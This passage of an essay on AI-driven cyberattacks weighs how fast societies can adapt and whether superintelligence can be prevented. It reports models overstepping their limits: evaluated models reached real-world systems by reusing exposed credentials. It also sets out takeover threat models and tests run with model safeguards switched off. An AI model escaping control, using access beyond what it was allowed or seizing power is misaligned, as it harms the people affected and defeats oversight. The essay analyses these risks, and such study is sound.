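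When Horne spoke, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, but their costs had fallen, largely because they could combine widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

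The two reports are compatible. Software makers were fixing newly discovered flaws, while attackers got in through familiar weaknesses that organisations had failed to fix. In terms of the earlier table, a few large companies acted quickly and many of the organisations using their products were slow. The NCSC blames years of underinvestment. Its *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed and that the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

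Defenders may not be able to keep up with attackers even if they have the same AI models. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital has to be sure an automatic repair will not shut down its equipment, whereas a criminal loses little if an attack fails.

In December the AI Security Institute published results from a much harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network and did not deliberately leave a way in. The table gives the results for three OpenAI models, as reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

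| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this result as a rapid advance since April. The models had no human help, but the institute had switched off their safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results therefore do not show that someone using the public version could break into a real company.

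The institute's tests do show how much depends on the safeguards. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, within days of the tests, and rated its cyber capability "Critical". The drop in median cost from $429 to $168 also supports Toner's point that a given level of capability gets cheaper over time, although these figures are for using a model, not training one. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, one with similar abilities could appear around May or June 2027, and its users could remove any safeguards.

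### When the buffer is too short

Toner acknowledges that adaptation might fail. A new technique might suddenly make models that are already widely available much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Improving the security of power and water companies might prove too difficult in the time available. Several threats could also arrive together while governments were dealing with economic or political turmoil caused by AI.

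The events of 2026 show how buffers can overlap. Mythos Preview succeeded against a weakly defended network about seven months before the tests in which GPT-6.2 Astra defeated a well-defended one. Organisations that needed a year to respond to the first result were still doing so when the second came. Extra delay would help them only if they could work faster than new threats appeared.

The history of technology gives mixed support for confidence that societies can adapt. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that road deaths began to fall around 1970 thanks to seat belts, safer cars, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving, even as the number of vehicles kept growing. But cars had been common in rich countries for decades by then, and a society with six months to adapt cannot count on a process that took so long.

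Gabe and Shimi (2026) are more pessimistic in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*. They argue that society has lost its ability to absorb technological shocks consistently, and that destructive uses of a technology are easier to find than constructive ones. Their examples include social media and industrially produced junk food. The harms in these examples spread gradually through products that many people wanted, so they may be weak evidence of how quickly a hospital would respond to an obvious attack, but they do suggest that institutions can fail to adapt even when they have years to do so.

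Poorer countries may find it hardest to prepare in time. A dangerous model would become available on the same date for them as for everyone else, but they often have fewer engineers, weaker health systems and less money for new equipment. A country that took two years to fix half its exposed systems would still have 84% of them exposed after a six-month buffer. It might also need longer to restore power after a successful attack on its grid.

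Some defences would reach poorer countries anyway. A software patch is close to a best-shot good, because one company can write it and users around the world can install it. Laboratories, reliable water supplies and trained staff are much harder to copy. If an American or Chinese company published a model once its own country was ready, criminals and insurgents could use it against people in countries that were not ready. A model is therefore not necessarily safe to publish just because its developer's country is prepared. A company or government could reduce the danger by helping other countries prepare, or by delaying publication until they have.

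### Preventing superintelligence

Toner's argument applies to people who misuse AI and leaves out AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and gain power over people. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against takeover, because societies have long experience with new technologies giving criminals and terrorists better tools but none with machines that are smarter and more capable than people.

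In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers using anything like current methods could not control the goals of a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. In their view, a superintelligence with goals its developers did not intend would have reasons to remove people who might interfere, and would be able to do so. Shelters and food stores would not save anyone, and nobody would get a second attempt at controlling it, so they want governments to stop anyone from building one.

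If their premises are right, preparation cannot replace prevention. The disagreement is mainly about the premises, and about whether a ban could last.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumptions about AI behind this view. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, rather than something like a separate species. Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organisations to limit how fast AI changes society. They also report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents wrote in an open-ended test, and take this as evidence that AI cannot yet do such research by itself.

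These points are reasons to doubt the fastest forecasts, but they don't show that superintelligence is impossible. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Slow adoption by organisations is also a weak safeguard against a hostile system. Kapoor and Narayanan note that a human attacker can use AI to do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it. An AI system acting against its developers would not have to wait either.

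Another reply is that not every system that escapes control would be a superintelligence. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems, according to Martin's September report. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or other credentials. Better ordinary security could have stopped many of them. Secure networks and DNA screening could also hinder a dangerous system of limited ability, even if they would not stop a superintelligence.

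Prevention may also be more practical for superintelligence than for misuse. Toner thinks export controls cannot stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but could limit who builds clusters of hundreds of thousands. As long as only such clusters can produce the most advanced systems, governments have few projects to watch. But once superintelligence is possible, it too becomes a fixed capability that costs developers less to reach each year. Yudkowsky and Soares recognise this problem, and would put even small collections of powerful chips under international monitoring and stop research into more efficient AI. A ban that began with a few companies would then cover many more people.

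Hendrycks and colleagues describe a way to stop dangerous projects without everyone's agreement. A state that feared a rival's attempt to build superintelligence could sabotage it, usually through cyberattacks and at worst by attacking data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already exists. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as an earlier treaty limited missile defences, because fortifying one might look like preparation for a bid to dominate everyone else.

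Sabotage makes prevention more like a best-shot good, because one capable rival is enough to stop a project. If three rivals each had an independent 50% chance of stopping a project, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 88%. But the unilateralist's curse creates a risk of war, since the most alarmed state decides when to attack. Stopping every project also becomes less likely as the number of projects grows. With ten projects, each with the same 88% chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping all of them would be only about 26%.
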